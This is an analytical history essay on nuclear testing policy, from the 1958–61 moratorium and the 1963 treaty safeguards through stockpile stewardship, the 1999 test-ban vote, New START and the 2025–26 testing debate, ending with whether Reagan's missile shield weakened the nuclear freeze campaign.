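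The moratorium ended for political and military reasons, not because of safety research. The negotiators could not agree on inspections, and the talks never recovered after the Soviets shot down an American spy plane in May 1960. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, under pressure from his own military, resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. On 5 September President John F. Kennedy ordered tests "in the laboratory and underground with no fall-out", words quoted at the head of *Plowshare*, an article by the Livermore physicist David Lombard. The two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. The superpowers eventually stopped spreading fallout by moving their tests underground, as the 1963 treaty required, rather than by building clean bombs.

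### The Drell panel and the case for safer warheads

By 1990 the laboratories' safety argument was about accidents, not fallout. That year the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to examine the safety of American warheads. They reported in December that newer computer models had raised doubts about some warheads previously thought safe, and recommended fitting modern safety features more widely.

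The debate that followed was about three features. Insensitive high explosive is nearly impossible to set off by accident. A fire-resistant pit contains the plutonium if aircraft fuel burns around the weapon. Enhanced detonation safety is an electrical system that keeps stray currents away from the detonators. Engineers can generally change the electrical system without altering the nuclear part of the weapon, but a new explosive or pit does alter it, and the laboratories wanted to test the result.

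Senator Bennett Johnston argued for such tests on 3 August 1992, according to the Congressional Record. He quoted a warning from a Livermore paper that most warheads in the smaller future stockpile would lack even the existing safety features. Livermore also wanted to develop a "binary" weapon, in which the explosive and the plutonium would stay apart until after launch. Johnston then entered into the record an official list of 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons.

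None of those 32 accidents had caused even a partial nuclear explosion, and only two, at Palomares in Spain and Thule in Greenland, had scattered nuclear material widely. But even if the accidents had all been alike, 32 without a nuclear explosion would be compatible with a risk of up to about 9% per accident. The useful sample is also smaller than 32, because in several early accidents the crew had kept the nuclear capsule out of the bomb, which made a nuclear explosion impossible.

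But the list also weakens Johnston's argument. Many of the aircraft accidents happened while crews were moving weapons or keeping armed bombers in the air, ready for war. The Air Force stopped those alert flights in 1968, partly because of the accidents at Palomares and Thule, and so removed one of the main sources of risk without any nuclear tests.

The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental campaign group, argued in *Nuclear Testing Ban* that the government would protect the public far better by spending a billion dollars on reducing exposure to lead, benzene and cadmium than by spending it on new warheads. That comparison is more convincing for the risk of scattered plutonium than for the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion, which would be much rarer but far worse.

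The league's argument and the accident record left open how many explosions the safety work needed. Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist who studied this question for Congress in 1991, thought a small number would be enough, which meant Congress could set a numerical limit in law.

### The 1992 testing law

The Soviet Union had announced a halt to its tests in October 1991, so pressure was building on the United States to follow. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney, who opposed a halt, disputed the claim that it would discourage countries such as Iraq and North Korea from seeking nuclear weapons, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. Even so, a test-ban amendment had 52 co-sponsors in the Senate by July.

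The House wanted to stop all tests for a year unless the former Soviet Union tested first. The Senate Appropriations Committee wanted to exempt any test that the president certified as necessary for safety. Johnston, who defended the exemption, understood that the government planned four or five tests that year, all but one of them for safety, so the committee's moratorium would have stopped about one test.

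Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell offered a compromise. It banned all tests until 1 July 1993, allowed a limited number after that and banned them again from 30 September 1996. The limits applied to three reporting periods:

| Period | Maximum number of tests | Reliability tests allowed | British tests allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 1993 to 30 September 1994 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
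| October 1994 to September 1995 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| October 1995 to September 1996 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 3 | 3 |

A reliability test checks whether a weapon still works. The president had to certify that each such test was vital to national security. Britain had no test site of its own and tested in Nevada. The amendment counted British tests towards the limit but was not explicit about reliability tests. If both counted, at least nine of the 15 tests would have been for safety.

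The safety tests came with conditions too. The president could test a warhead for safety only after engineers had fitted it with a modern safety feature, under a plan that weighed the feature's costs against its benefits. Before testing, the president also had to send Congress a yearly report that included a schedule for resuming test talks with Russia and a plan for an international ban by the end of September 1996. Congress then had 90 days to object.

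The Hatfield amendment reversed the usual relationship between a safety programme and a moratorium. Johnston's committee would have let testing continue for as long as there was safety work to do, but the amendment set a fixed date for testing to end, whether or not the work was finished.

The Senate passed the measure by 55 votes to 40, according to The Reagan Vision's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium*, and President George H. W. Bush signed it into law on 2 October. The final version added that the ban beginning in 1996 would lapse if a foreign state tested after that date, according to the older wording preserved in Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018). India and Pakistan tested in 1998, which lifted the legal prohibition, but the United States did not resume testing.

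### Why Clinton used none of the 15 tests

President Bill Clinton could have resumed testing in July 1993. Instead, in a radio address on 3 July, he extended the halt until at least September 1994, provided that no other country tested. He said that a review had found American weapons to be safe and reliable. He accepted that more tests could make them somewhat safer, but he thought the damage to American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons would outweigh this gain, since other countries would probably resume testing too.

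Clinton therefore accepted that the laboratories might be right, but treated safer warheads as a modest benefit to weigh against other things, as Eisenhower's advisers had treated the clean bomb. The law made this easier because it permitted the tests without requiring any. China broke his condition by testing that October, but he kept the halt in place and later extended it again.

The safety argument thus won permission for 15 explosions, but none took place. It did not prevent or delay the halt, although the permission may have made it easier for some senators to vote for the law. The laboratories received funding in return. Congress set aside $211.3 million for the Nevada test site in the 1994 fiscal year, including money to stay ready to resume underground tests, according to OpenJurist's *50 USC 2531*. It also began funding stockpile stewardship, a programme for looking after warheads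 without exploding them.

Small experiments like those of 1960 and 1961 became an issue again in 1995, when a defence bill proposed a new hydronuclear programme. The Congressional Record shows that Exon tried to remove the programme from the bill. That summer a group of independent scientists, chaired by Drell, advised the government that such low-yield nuclear tests would have limited value. In August Clinton backed a treaty banning nuclear explosions of any size.

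## What did governments pay at home for test bans and arms treaties?

When President Clinton backed a ban on all nuclear explosions in August 1995, he also promised six measures to protect American nuclear forces under the ban. President Kennedy had made a similar deal in 1963. He had already reached agreement with Moscow, but he still needed the support of his generals and two-thirds of the Senate, who wanted something in return.

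### The four safeguards of 1963

In the spring of 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued for more nuclear tests, saying the United States could keep its lead only through "an energetic test program in all environments", as Burr and Montford recount. They also doubted that anyone could catch the Soviets cheating. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, recalled the military warning that the Soviets might test bombs behind the moon, according to Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (2003).

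In Moscow that July, Khrushchev refused to allow even one inspection on Soviet territory, so the negotiators gave up on a complete ban. The Limited Test Ban Treaty covered only tests that other countries could detect without inspectors. This dealt with much of the Chiefs' worry about cheating, but according to the Congressional Research Service, they now feared that a treaty would cause "euphoria" and lead the country to lower its guard.

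Burr and Montford think that the treaty would have been doomed if the Chiefs had testified against it. The Chiefs agreed to support it on four conditions:

- The United States would run a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme of underground tests.
- It would maintain modern weapons laboratories, with research that would attract and keep good scientists.
- It would stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly, in case the Soviet Union broke the treaty or American security required it.
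- It would get better at detecting foreign tests and at following Soviet and Chinese weapons work.

The third condition probably reflected recent experience. After the Soviet Union ended the moratorium in September 1961, the United States did not test in the atmosphere again until the following April.

Senators wanted to hear these promises from Kennedy himself. Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen, the Democratic and Republican leaders in the Senate, went to see him, and on 10 September he sent them a letter of "unqualified and unequivocal assurances". In it, he reworded the Chiefs' four safeguards and added promises about Cuba, East Germany and peaceful nuclear explosions. The Congressional Research Service credits the letter with winning over Dirksen and, through him, the Senate, which approved the treaty two weeks later by 80 votes to 19.

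Dirksen may have wanted to vote for the treaty anyway. He told the Senate that he did not want his tombstone to record that he had known about Hiroshima and failed to take a first step. If he already wanted to vote for it, the letter mainly gave him an answer for Republicans who thought the treaty was weak.

Kennedy had to settle with the Joint Chiefs before he knew how the Senate would vote. The treaty received 80 of the 99 votes cast, 14 more than the 66 it needed, so he may have conceded more than he had to, but it could easily have lost more than 14 votes if the Chiefs had opposed it.

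### What the limited treaty changed

The number of American underground nuclear tests fell from about 56 in 1962, the year before the treaty, to 45 in 1964, the year after it, and averaged around 45 a year for the rest of the decade. The total number of American tests fell more sharply, from 96 to 45, because about 40 of the 1962 tests were above ground or under water. That year was exceptional. Both superpowers were testing heavily after the moratorium, and the four countries that then had nuclear weapons carried out a record 178 tests, according to Kimball and Boese.

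Burr and Montford argue that the treaty helped both superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. Kimball and Boese say Kennedy accepted this in return for the Chiefs' support. But the dispute over inspections would have prevented the treaty from banning underground tests anyway, and the United States was already conducting dozens of them. The Chiefs gained a promise that the president would make full use of what the treaty allowed.

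In 1971 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, credited underground tests conducted since the 1963 test ban with making the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles possible. Without those tests, he said, US missiles would have been at best a fraction as effective against defended targets. The ban did very little to slow the arms race, as some of its supporters had hoped it would.

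People who feared fallout got nearly everything they wanted from the treaty. Neither superpower tested in the atmosphere afterwards, although France continued until 1974 and China until 1980. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 government study which tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

The end of fallout also weakened the campaign for a complete ban, because the explosions that had frightened people most were over. In the campaign model, the treaty had the same effect as a good programme, because it gave many supporters most of what they wanted and left them less reason to fight for the rest. Governments did not finish negotiating a complete ban until 1996. Meanwhile, the money Kennedy had promised the laboratories helped to sustain institutions with a strong interest in testing. Even so, rejecting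 the deal in 1963 would probably have meant no treaty at all.

The promise to stay ready for atmospheric tests did not last. Readiness was expensive, and underground tests had made atmospheric ones less useful. The original commitment was to maintain facilities for resuming tests "promptly", but in 1976 President Gerald Ford reduced it to a "basic capability". In 1993 Congress prohibited any spending on readiness.

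By 1990 limits on testing had become much easier to pass. That year the Senate voted 98 to 0 for two treaties from the 1970s that capped underground explosions at 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Senators attached safeguards again, but said only that these "should be an important ingredient" in decisions about programmes and funding.

### Stewardship in place of testing

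Clinton could not repeat Kennedy's offer because a complete ban would end the underground tests the Chiefs had valued most. In *Remarks Announcing a Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban* (Clinton, 1995), he relied instead on stockpile stewardship, which Congress had set up in 1993. The table compares the earlier safeguards with the final wording in the White House's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Safeguards* (1997).

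| Subject | 1963 | 1990 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads | Aggressive underground tests | Underground tests within treaty limits | Stewardship without nuclear tests |
| Laboratories | Modern facilities and research that keeps scientists | Same | Same |
| Resuming banned tests | Facilities to test promptly in the atmosphere | Basic capability | Basic capability |
| Watching other countries | Better monitoring and intelligence | Same, as two safeguards | Same, as two safeguards |
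| Leaving the treaty | Not covered | Not covered | President prepared to withdraw and test if a critical type of warhead can't be certified |

The item in the last row was new. Each year the defence and energy secretaries would consult the laboratory directors and the commander of American nuclear forces, and report whether the warheads were safe and reliable. If the secretaries lost confidence in an important type of warhead, the president would be prepared to leave the treaty and resume tests. Clinton said he did not believe he or any later president would have to do this.

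Under the stewardship programme, technicians take some warheads out of the stockpile every year, dismantle them and look for corrosion and other signs of ageing. They then replace parts that have failed or seem likely to fail, preferably with identical ones. That can be difficult after 20 or 30 years, because suppliers close and environmental rules forbid some of the old chemicals. When engineers refurbished the W76, a submarine missile warhead first deployed in 1978, they had to relearn how to make a material called Fogbank. Barry Hannah, who chaired the group in charge of the work, said they copied the original process as exactly as they could wherever they did not fully understand it.

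Scientists also run experiments that reproduce parts of a nuclear explosion. In one kind, they use ordinary explosives to crush a metal that stands in for plutonium and X-ray it as it collapses. This shows how the first stage of a warhead behaves up to the point where a real one would begin to release nuclear energy. To study the later stages, the government planned the National Ignition Facility at Livermore. Its 192 laser beams would heat a tiny target with 500 trillion watts for three billionths of a second, according to *Laboratory Testing in a Test Ban/Non-Proliferation Regime* (Veiluva, Burroughs and colleagues, 1995). Scientists use results like these to improve the computer models with which they estimate whether an ageing warhead would still work.

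James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, described this plan's weaknesses at a U.S. Senate hearing in October 1997 (*Safety and Reliability of the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent*, 1997). A two-dimensional model is good enough for a new warhead, which is symmetrical, but warheads decay unevenly as they age and then need a three-dimensional model, which Schlesinger said even the improved computers would not be able to handle. He expected the new facilities to take about a decade to complete and several more years to produce useful results. American designers had expected their warheads to last about 20 years, and many would soon be older than that.

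Congress appropriated $68.9 billion for the programme from 1996 to 2008, or about $5.3 billion a year. The budget grew by an average of 5.2% a year before adjusting for inflation, a rate that would raise it by more than 80% over 12 years. The United States would have needed much of the programme even without a treaty, because it had stopped testing in 1992 and still had thousands of warheads to look after.

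The laboratories accepted the arrangement, although they would have preferred to keep testing. Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, acknowledged that "there is no substitute for full-systems testing". Other officials at the laboratories and the Energy Department told Senate staff that the stewardship programme might not be enough, and one said it was "just the best we can do". Nearly all of them wanted to delay joining the treaty until the programme was further along.

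Schlesinger thought that the laboratories' acceptance depended on the question they were asked. The government asked how best to maintain confidence in the weapons once tests had ended, and the laboratories designed the best programme they could. If it had asked how to maximise confidence, they would have replied that they needed occasional small tests. They also had little power to refuse, because under the 1992 testing law American tests were due to end in 1996 whether or not their directors cooperated. Holding out might have left them with neither tests nor new facilities.

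By 2009 the defence and energy secretaries had given the president 13 annual assurances that the stockpile was sound. These are encouraging, but the secretaries relied partly on laboratories whose budgets depended on stewardship. An outside panel could check the reasoning behind the assurances, but only a nuclear explosion, which the treaty would forbid, could directly test whether the stockpile was sound.

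### Why the treaty lost in 1999

The Senate took up the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999. The Joint Chiefs supported it with the safeguards, as they had supported the 1963 treaty, but this time the treaty won only 48 of the 67 votes it needed. Only four Republicans voted in favour, along with every Democrat except one, who voted "present".

The Republicans did not object to the safeguards. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and helped lead the opposition to the treaty, said, "We do not have any problems with the safeguards." The Senate added them to the treaty resolution without objection and then rejected the treaty.

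Opponents had little reason to trade their votes for these safeguards because they could expect to get most of them anyway. If Congress is going to build the laboratory regardless, the imaginary senator who would accept 3 units of harm from a test ban to get a laboratory worth 5 can vote against the ban and still have her 5 units. By 1999 Congress had been funding stewardship for several years, and the United States had kept funding its laboratories and intelligence agencies without any treaty. Those programmes continued after the vote.

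Unlike the rest of the package, the exit clause mattered only if the treaty passed. The Senate's version was stricter than Clinton's because it would have required the president to withdraw if he determined that tests were necessary. But this would not have reassured a senator who thought that officials would be slow to admit a problem, or that a future president would be reluctant to leave a popular treaty.

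The safeguards also depended on stewardship, a programme that was still unfinished. In 1963, by contrast, the main safeguard had been underground testing, which the laboratories were already doing. When Thad Cochran, the Republican who chaired the 1997 hearing, asked whether the laboratories' assurance was "good enough", the experts could not yet say. Senators also disagreed about matters that stewardship could not affect, such as whether other countries could hide small tests and whether a ban would stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

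### Complaints about the price

Disarmament groups thought the US government was paying for the work that a test ban ought to end. Veiluva and colleagues, writing for the Western States Legal Foundation and Greenpeace, pointed out that the Pentagon wanted to remain able to design, build and certify new warheads without nuclear tests. They put the cost of building and running the National Ignition Facility at about $4.5 billion. They thought that investing so much in its laboratories would make the United States less willing to work towards nuclear disarmament, as it had promised to do in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

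They also questioned why American warheads had to be so reliable. To deter an attack, a country needs only a reasonable chance that its retaliation will work. If 10% of 1,000 warheads failed, 900 would still explode. Precise performance matters more to a country that wants to destroy an enemy's missiles in a first strike. This argument is strong, but it holds only if warheads fail independently. A single ageing part could disable every warhead of the same design, and inspections are a sensible way to look for one.

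The treaty's opponents complained that the government was spending too little, or spending it on the wrong things. The Y-12 warhead factory in Tennessee still used a steam plant built in 1954, and some power lines at the Pantex warhead plant in Texas were up to 50 years old. Defense Secretary Robert Gates warned of a "serious brain drain" among weapons designers. One of the main types of earthquake sensor used to detect foreign tests had been out of production for ten years.

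Supporters of the treaty could reply that Congress had given stewardship an average of 1.9% more than presidents requested. Both sides had a point, because Congress can fund the world's largest laser and still neglect a steam plant, particularly when no safeguard covers factories. The Joint Chiefs had not asked for a factory safeguard in 1963, presumably because the factories were fairly new and were producing thousands of warheads.

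The Congressional Research Service traced much of the dispute to vague drafting. The safeguards set goals, such as modern laboratories, but no standard for judging whether the government had met them. A guaranteed budget would have been easier to check, but would have measured spending instead of results. The Service suggested that Congress could set up an office to monitor the promises, or ask the laboratory directors and their critics to testify every year. Either would have helped senators see whether the government was delivering what they had voted for.

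### New START and the promise of new warhead money

In 2010 President Barack Obama sought Senate approval for New START, a treaty with Russia that limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. The Democrats and their allies had 58 senators, so they needed nine Republicans if every senator voted.

Jon Kyl of Arizona did most of the bargaining for the Republicans. He had voted against the test ban in 1999, and in 2008 he and two colleagues had written to President George W. Bush about how to "halt the decline" in the American nuclear deterrent. Kyl wanted more money to modernise warheads and the ageing plants and laboratories that maintained them. The Obama administration promised about $80 billion over ten years and raised that to about $85 billion in November 2010.

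Kyl voted against the treaty, but the Senate approved it on 22 December by 71 votes to 26, with the support of 13 Republicans. They included both senators from Tennessee, where the Y-12 factory was due to get a new uranium plant, and Cochran, who had been very doubtful about stewardship. Two days before the vote, Obama had written to Cochran and other senators responsible for the budget, promising to request the money. The concessions Kyl had demanded therefore seem to have helped win over some of his colleagues.

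This offer had an advantage over the safeguards of 1999 because much of the money was new, and Republicans could not be sure that a Democratic president would keep asking for it if they defeated his treaty. But once they had voted, they had to rely on his promise. Funding soon fell behind schedule. Congress cut the request for 2012 during a wider fight over government spending, and the administration then asked for less than it had planned for 2013 and postponed a large plutonium building at Los Alamos.

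Spending later recovered. The annual budget for warheads and the plants and laboratories that support them rose from about $6.4 billion in 2010 to more than $19 billion in 2024. Total spending over the first ten years roughly matched what Obama had promised, with the sharpest increases after 2017. By then Obama had left office, and concern about Russia and China probably mattered more than his 2010 promise. New START expired in February 2026, but the modernisation programme continued.

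### The testing halt since 2025

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. It was not clear what he meant. As Lewis and Stein explained in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (2025), the Energy Department is responsible for nuclear warheads and already tests them in many ways without a nuclear explosion. Some people thought he meant missiles, and later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle the matter.

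Losey reported in *Experts* (2025) that experts warned other countries would resume explosive tests if the United States did, and would use them to catch up. Eisenhower's advisers made much the same argument in 1958.

In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, ruled out a return to huge atmospheric explosions but said the United States would match what he described as secret Chinese and Russian tests. *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) reports that his main evidence was a magnitude 2.75 tremor on 22 June 2020, which he attributed to a Chinese nuclear test in a large underground cavity. China called the accusation "outright lies". The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, found no conclusive evidence of an explosion and saw nothing unusual in satellite images of the site.

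The international organisation that monitors tests did not detect one either. But its head, Robert Floyd, said its sensors can reliably detect only explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, so they could have missed a smaller test. In 1995, Clinton had also said that American monitoring could not detect very small tests with high confidence, and he had promised more research to improve it.

In March 2026 another State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, told senators that the government had still made "no decision" about what a testing programme would look like, according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026). He did not rule out underground explosions. Both he and Yeaw said that the United States was at an "intolerable" disadvantage because its rivals were testing. Neither man based his case on a failure of American warheads, so the dispute had moved away from the problem that stewardship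 was meant to solve.

That September the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after warheads, set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada. It wanted to learn how to detect a nuclear test in a large chamber, where the surrounding space muffles the shock before it reaches the rock (NNSA, 2026). Some officials had recommended chemical explosives for such research in 1960, and using them let the agency do the research without ending the halt in nuclear testing.

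The halt was still in place in late November 2026. The most recent known nuclear test was North Korea's in 2017, according to Kommersant's *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний*. Floyd told the newspaper that a test by any major power could set off a "domino effect", and Russia has said it would test if the United States did.

The complete ban has never formally entered into force. Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* reports that 188 countries had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it by November. But the treaty requires ratification by 44 named countries, and only 35 of them have ratified it. That is the same number as in 2009, because Indonesia has ratified since then and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), an article from an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons,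 says that every signatory is complying with the treaty, which the American government disputes.

Stewardship has also drawn suspicion. Iran has signed the treaty but not ratified it. In November, according to Mehr News' *Iran slams silence towards US attacks on its nuclear sites*, Iran's envoy said that American subcritical experiments were hard to reconcile with the treaty. These experiments use nuclear material but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. Iran has its own quarrel with the United States, which attacked its nuclear sites, but disarmament groups made a similar objection in 1995.

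Meanwhile, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, were in Namibia rehearsing the kind of inspection that Khrushchev had refused in 1963. Floyd described the exercise in Chernenko's interview, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*. Inspectors like these could investigate the next suspicious tremor in China only if the treaty were in force, which cannot happen until both China and the United States ratify it.

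## Did the Strategic Defense Initiative defeat the nuclear freeze campaign?

Unlike Kennedy, Clinton and Obama, who offered programmes to senators who disliked a treaty, Reagan offered one to a public that wanted a limit. In March 1983 he answered the nuclear freeze campaign by promising research into a missile shield, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). By the end of 1984 the campaign had lost most of its force, and some historians and former officials give SDI much of the credit. SDI probably did help Reagan shift the debate away from the freeze proposal. But most Americans went on favouring a freeze, and the campaign had problems that had little to do with missile defence.

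### A proposal for the middle of the road

Randall Forsberg presented her proposal, the Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race, to a meeting of pacifists and environmentalists in 1979. She reasoned that the two superpowers could already destroy each other many times over, so more weapons would only raise the risk of war, especially if they were accurate enough to hit the other side's missiles. A freeze would stop the build-up and might later lead to cuts.

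As Santese explains, Forsberg wanted the Call to appeal to people outside the peace movement because she thought no disarmament campaign could succeed without "middle-of-the-road citizens". The Call applied to both the United States and the Soviet Union, so nobody had to hope that the Soviets would follow an American example. Forsberg also claimed that each country could check on the other by existing means, such as satellites, more easily than under the complicated arms agreements of the 1970s.

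Early results suggested that she had judged these citizens well. In November 1980, activists put a freeze to the vote in parts of western Massachusetts. Reagan carried 33 of the communities that voted on it, and the freeze passed in 30 of those, according to the historian Maar in *A Force to be Reckoned With*.

Reagan then gave the campaign some of its best arguments. *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* (Peterson, 2011) recounts that in 1981 he proposed raising the defence budget from $162 billion to $343 billion in five years while cutting 83 social programmes. That October he said that a limited nuclear war was possible. Even before this remark, a Gallup poll found that 47% of Americans thought a nuclear confrontation with the Soviet Union was likely within ten years.

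The campaign was at its strongest in 1982. Nearly a million people rallied for a freeze in New York on 12 June, in what Maar calls the largest protest rally in American history. In August the House of Representatives came within two votes of endorsing a freeze. In that autumn's referendums, the freeze won in eight of nine states by Maar's count and nine of ten by Santese's, which includes Wisconsin. Only Arizona rejected it. California approved it by 52% to 48%.

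### Reagan's first attempts to answer the freeze

In the spring of 1982, William Clark, Reagan's national security adviser, set up a group of officials from several departments to counter the freeze campaign. They wanted to keep worried people from becoming activists, which meant Reagan had to show that he was worried too.

That spring, White House staff wrote explicitly about co-opting the freeze movement. James Cicconi, an aide to Reagan's chief of staff, argued that the administration would have to adopt "freeze language" to co-opt any significant part of it. Red Cavaney, who worked on relations with outside groups, thought it would be extremely difficult to neutralise the campaign completely, and advised his colleagues not to mock its supporters, whose beliefs might have strong moral roots.

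In a speech at Eureka College on 9 May, Reagan proposed talks with the Soviet Union on cutting long-range nuclear weapons. Santese thinks public pressure forced Reagan to make this offer before he had finished the arms build-up he considered necessary for successful negotiations.

The administration also tried to divide and discredit the campaign. The Catholic bishops were drafting a letter against the arms race, and an anonymous memo that circulated in the White House in December 1982 recommended using the issue of abortion to split them. Reagan said that foreign agents had helped to organise the New York demonstration. An FBI report released in March 1983 found that the Soviet government did not directly control or manipulate the movement.

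None of this had worked very well by the start of 1983. Voters had approved the freeze almost everywhere it was on the ballot, and Reagan had lost effective control of the House in the midterm elections. His approval rating was down to 35%, though he also faced unemployment above 10%.

### What the shield offered

In August 1982 Reagan told a Catholic audience that the freeze campaign's ideas were "obsolete". On 8 March 1983, in a speech to evangelical Christians, he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and said he would agree to a freeze "if only we could freeze the Soviets' global desires". Two weeks later he took a quite different tone in his television address on missile defence, asking American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete".

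A freeze would have left both countries with enough warheads to destroy each other, as Forsberg herself said they could, whereas Reagan was now talking about removing the threat altogether. George Shultz, his secretary of state, wrote in a passage of his memoirs posted by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation that the speech provided "a potent argument" against the freeze movement. He believed that many Americans found a shield more appealing than "a mere nuclear freeze".

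Frances FitzGerald, in her history of SDI, *Way Out There in the Blue*, argued that Reagan's domestic troubles explain the speech. As Santese summarises her case, Reagan's popularity was falling and the House was about to vote on the freeze. In May Congress would vote again on the MX, a new ten-warhead missile it had refused to fund the previous year. A hopeful speech about defence might help with all of these problems and win over part of the freeze movement.

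The campaign's leaders found SDI very hard to organise against. The United States was due to deploy new missiles in Western Europe in late 1983, so their opponents had a deadline and knew which bases to march to. SDI was only research, and nobody could say what the shield would look like, where it would go or when it would be ready. The campaign added some information about SDI to its fact sheets but held no public events specifically about it. For the rest of 1983 it concentrated on the freeze and the missiles in Europe.

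The wording of the Call may have made this harder. It covered nuclear weapons and the means of delivering them, but not research on a non-nuclear shield, so the United States could have accepted the whole freeze and carried on with SDI.

Activists therefore had to make separate arguments against the shield. They said it would start an arms race in space and violate the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide missile defences. The administration replied that the treaty allowed research. Few voters were likely to follow this dispute. In a February 1985 poll, 83% of Americans said they had not known of a treaty with the Soviet Union "not to protect Americans" from missiles. The question's wording was loaded, and the poll is reproduced in a lobbying document, the Strategic Defense Initiative Coalition's *A Proposal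 to Promote the Strategic Defense Initiative*.

### Did Reagan want a shield for its own sake?

Reagan was interested in missile defence long before the freeze campaign. Edward Teller, one of the physicists who had promoted the clean bomb, told Shultz that Reagan visited Livermore in 1967, soon after his election as governor of California, to hear about using nuclear explosions to stop incoming missiles. In July 1979 Reagan toured an underground military command centre in Colorado and learned that its staff could track a Soviet missile but not stop it. "There must be something better than this," he said, according to Martin Anderson, an adviser who was with him.

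Republicans promised research on missile defence in their 1980 platform. A small group began discussing the subject secretly in the White House in September 1981, five months before supporters of the freeze introduced a freeze resolution in the House of Representatives.

In *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, Lettow (2006) traces Reagan's motives back to 1945. Reagan, then a film actor, planned to read an anti-nuclear poem at a Hollywood rally, but his studio stopped him. Lettow argues that Reagan wanted to abolish nuclear weapons from then on and saw a missile shield as the way to make abolition safe. None of his advisers shared this vision.

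Lettow admires Reagan, and he gave this account at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute that had promoted missile defence in the 1980s. He also infers a lot from the Livermore visit, saying that Reagan did not endorse what he saw because it relied on nuclear explosions. Teller remembered only that Reagan asked many questions and gave no opinion. But Shultz also concluded that SDI was Reagan's own idea. Shultz's view is harder to dismiss because the announcement had surprised him and he thought Reagan had launched the programme badly.

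The clearest evidence of a political motive comes from people urging Reagan on. In July 1982 Teller wrote to him that the technology would be "a uniquely effective reply" to supporters of a freeze. Gregory Fossedal of the Heritage Foundation predicted that a system of anti-missile satellites would turn the movement "inside out". But Robert McFarlane, Clark's deputy at the White House, later told Shultz that he had supported SDI mainly in the hope of getting the Soviets' attention in arms talks, after the administration had failed to find an acceptable way of basing the MX.

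The White House memos quoted by Maar and Peterson propose speeches, press work, arms talks and use of the abortion issue, but not a missile shield. The officials assigned to fight the freeze in 1982 do not seem to have thought of it.

Reagan's advisers had noticed the political appeal of missile defence before the freeze campaign began. In a 1979 memo, Anderson told him that Americans would probably find it much more appealing than the prospect of revenge. Reagan's campaign managers did not use the idea because they thought the word "nuclear" would alarm voters. By 1983 voters were already alarmed, so the freeze campaign probably helps to explain why Reagan spoke when he did and why he talked so much about ridding the world of nuclear weapons. It does not explain why he wanted a shield. Whether he was sincere may have made little difference to the freeze campaign, since his offer could draw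 away its supporters just as easily either way.

### Americans wanted both

Despite the speech, the House passed the freeze resolution on 4 May 1983. Members had first amended it so that a freeze would lapse if weapons cuts did not follow within a reasonable time. Later that month Congress released money for the MX, the kind of missile a freeze would have stopped. That autumn the Senate set the freeze aside.

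Public support for a freeze held up much better. Gallup last asked about it in September 1984, 18 months after Reagan's speech, and found 78% in favour. Santese treats the pollsters' later switch to questions about SDI as a sign that Reagan had redefined the issue. That reading is reasonable, but the switch is evidence of what pollsters considered topical, not of a change in public opinion.

| Date | Pollster | What people were asked about | In favour |
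|---|---|---|---|
| June 1981 | Gallup | A Soviet-American agreement to build no more nuclear weapons | 72% |
| March 1982 | Newsweek | A nuclear freeze | 60% |
| April 1982 | NBC News and Associated Press | A freeze by both countries | 74% |
| 1982 | Sindlinger | Defences against incoming missiles | 86% |
| 1984 | Penn and Schoen | A space-based missile defence | 75% |
| September 1984 | Gallup | A nuclear freeze | 78% |
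| February 1985 | Finkelstein | "Star Wars" | 38% |

The questions differ too much to show small changes, and the sponsors of the Sindlinger and Penn and Schoen polls wanted a stronger defence. Still, nothing here suggests that the speech turned people against a freeze. It did not create the desire for a shield either, because missile defence was already very popular in 1982, the year the freeze won its referendums. If 86% of Americans favoured missile defence and 74% favoured a freeze, at least 60% favoured both.

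Penn and Schoen found that 54% of respondents wanted to go on developing missile defences even if there were a freeze, and 34% did not. The campaign model depends on people seeing the programme as an alternative to the limit, but many Americans evidently did not see it that way.

When a Sindlinger poll in May 1985 made people choose how to deal with a Soviet advantage in land-based missiles, more preferred SDI to a freeze. But the question assumed a Soviet advantage, which made a freeze at existing levels look like a poor idea. The result shows that Reagan could win the argument when he set its terms.

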